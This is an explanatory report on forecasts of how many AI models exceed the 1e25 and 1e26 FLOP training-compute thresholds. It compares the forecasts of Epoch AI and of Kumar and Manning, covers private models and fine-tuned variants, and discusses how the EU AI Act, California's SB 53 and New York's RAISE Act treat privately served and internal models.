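Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 at the four highest thresholds and was off by an average of 5 models. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. An error of 5 is small compared with the 44 notable base models of 2023 that had compute figures, but it is more than the three models known to be above 1e26. In this test, the researchers extrapolated compute directly instead of estimating it from cluster spending, so they did not test that step. They also checked the predictions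 against their own database, so models missing from it are absent from both the data used to make the predictions and the counts used to check them.

The two forecasts give similar numbers for the end of 2026, 24 and about 30, but count different models. Kumar and Manning count models that developers release to the public. Epoch AI counts publicly known models that had their own new training run and would qualify as notable. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, so it fits Epoch AI's description but not Kumar and Manning's. Neither forecast covers models unknown outside the company that developed them.

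### Adding private models and variants to a forecast

Kumar and Manning's forecast is the easier one to extend to private models, because it excludes all of them by definition. If developers train one privately served model for every five they release, with the same mix of sizes, the forecast counts rise by a fifth. This is equivalent to allocating 6% of all AI compute to private models when released models get 30%.

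Their method allocates compute to models, so a fine-tuned variant that gets nearly all its compute from its base model has no natural place in the count. If each model above the threshold, released or private, leads to two fine-tuned versions, both are also above the threshold under the cumulative rule, and the count triples. Under the European Commission's one-third test, a version counts only if another company adds a large amount of compute. If one version in ten passes that test, the count rises by a fifth.

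| Models counted above 1e26 FLOP | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released models (Kumar and Manning) | 24 | 45 to 148 |
| Plus privately served models | 29 | 54 to 178 |
| Plus variants that pass the one-third test | 35 | 65 to 213 |
| Plus all variants instead | 86 | 162 to 533 |

Each step multiplies the 2026 and 2028 counts by the same factor, so growth between the two years is the same in every row, even though the last row is 3.6 times the first. The choice of row therefore matters to a regulator planning how many people to hire, but not to an analyst interested only in growth.

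The assumptions are invented, and the constant ones are probably the least realistic. If developers become more secretive and train as many private models as public ones by 2028, the private models would double that year's additions and change the growth rate.

The calculation also leaves out models that pass the threshold only through later training. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP includes eleven between 2.5e25 and 1e26. Cursor reports that later training quadrupled the total compute for Composer 2, and the same proportional increase would bring any of those eleven to at least 1e26.

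Anthropic's recent models show how much a forecast depends on whether it counts products, models or training runs. Mythos 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are four products, but the last two share one underlying model. In backslashN's thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 after more pretraining, not a new run. If he is right, and if the older pair also share a model, the four products are two models from one distinct training run.

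### What the record shows in late 2026

Epoch AI also keeps a list of publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 1e25 FLOP to train. The list has 33 entries, and Epoch names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. Two entries, Grok 3 (4.6e26 FLOP) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5e26 FLOP), exceed 1e26 FLOP.

The list ends around the middle of 2025 and does not include Grok 4. Epoch AI's list of notable models up to September 2025 includes Grok 4 and puts GPT-4.5 at 2.1e26 FLOP, compared with 6.4e25 in the older list. Epoch AI's list has no figure above 1e26 for Claude Opus 4. Two or three models are therefore known to be above 1e26, depending on the list, or four if an analyst accepts the higher figure for every model.

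Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, only an argument that they must be large enough. Of the other 25, thirteen are below 3e25, so an error of a factor of three, which Epoch AI allows even for its "Confident" records, could put them below the threshold. Inflection-2.5's developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4e24, but the researchers raised the figure to 1e25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much.

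Several other figures are estimated from benchmark scores. For models whose compute was known, this method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek's older V2 model, it gave 4.6e24, while the true figure was 1.0e24.

The list also treats fine-tuned models inconsistently. Epoch AI says it does not count releases built on the same large model separately, but it lists o1 and o3 as well as GPT-4o, which may be their base. Removing o1 and o3 would leave 31 models.

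Private models are unlikely to get onto the list. The researchers looked for candidates among recent releases from leading laboratories, top scores on public leaderboards, and the most-downloaded language models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. A model that only chosen customers can use may appear in none of these. Llama 4 Behemoth is on the list because Meta announced it, and Epoch AI added it while Meta was still training it.

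Epoch AI's median forecast for the start of 2026 was 10 models above 1e26 FLOP, but the public record shows three or four released by then. Even its conservative scenario has about 10 by the start of 2027. Missing compute figures for the strongest models of 2026 explain part of the shortfall.

Some of the shortfall is probably real. Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although the pattern of earlier GPT models implied that it would use about 1e27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 chips and that he didn't expect one until 2027. Epoch AI's median scenario puts the first models above 1e27 FLOP in 2026, about a year after the first above 1e26. The number of notable models also fell in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, while the forecast assumes 18% growth a year. Anthropic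 has since disclosed that most of its 2026 releases were under 1e26 FLOP.

The forecasts for the higher threshold were therefore probably too high for the end of 2026, though there is too little evidence to say by how much. Far more models pass the 1e25 threshold, and outsiders doubt that a developer's best model is among them only when the developer withholds a lot of information.

### Which private models the laws cover

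The EU's AI Act places its duties on companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act defines this as the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. If a developer sells access to fifty chosen companies and some of them are in the EU, the model is on the market even if the public can't use it.

Internal-only models are mostly outside the Act. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, says the duties should also not apply to a developer's own model used for purely internal processes, if these aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The first condition is hard to apply to an AI laboratory. If an internal model writes much of the code for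 the company's products, a regulator could argue that it is essential to them, and the company could answer that it is an ordinary development tool.

California's SB 53 covers private models more clearly. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making the model available to a third party for use. One customer is enough, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Developers above the law's revenue cut-off must also publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks. New York has amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely, so the same reading probably applies there.

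Neither 2025 forecast counts exactly the models these rules cover. A count for the EU would have to include released models and those served privately to customers in Europe. A count for California's internal-use duties would have to include every model above 1e26 FLOP that a large developer has trained and uses, even if it has never announced the model. Kumar and Manning count only released models, which is too narrow for either purpose. Epoch AI's count is closer to what the EU rules cover, but it leaves out models that aren't notable.

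How a law counts operations can also decide whether a model passes. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, regulatory frameworks often leave out some compute. Counting part of it could move a model at 9e25 FLOP past California's threshold.

The threshold may exclude a larger number of strong models than secrecy does. A Claude model under 1e26 FLOP is outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model even if anyone can use it. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said relying on 1e26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the regulations. The 1e25 threshold that Anthropic now recommends would have covered 33 known models by mid-2025, compared with two at 1e26.

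In an essay of November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal law that would extend the rules to more of the work inside AI companies. Developers would assess a model's risks before each new training run, before using the model internally, and before releasing it commercially, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A forecast for that law would have to include training runs that never produce a product, and no public data set could provide a starting count.
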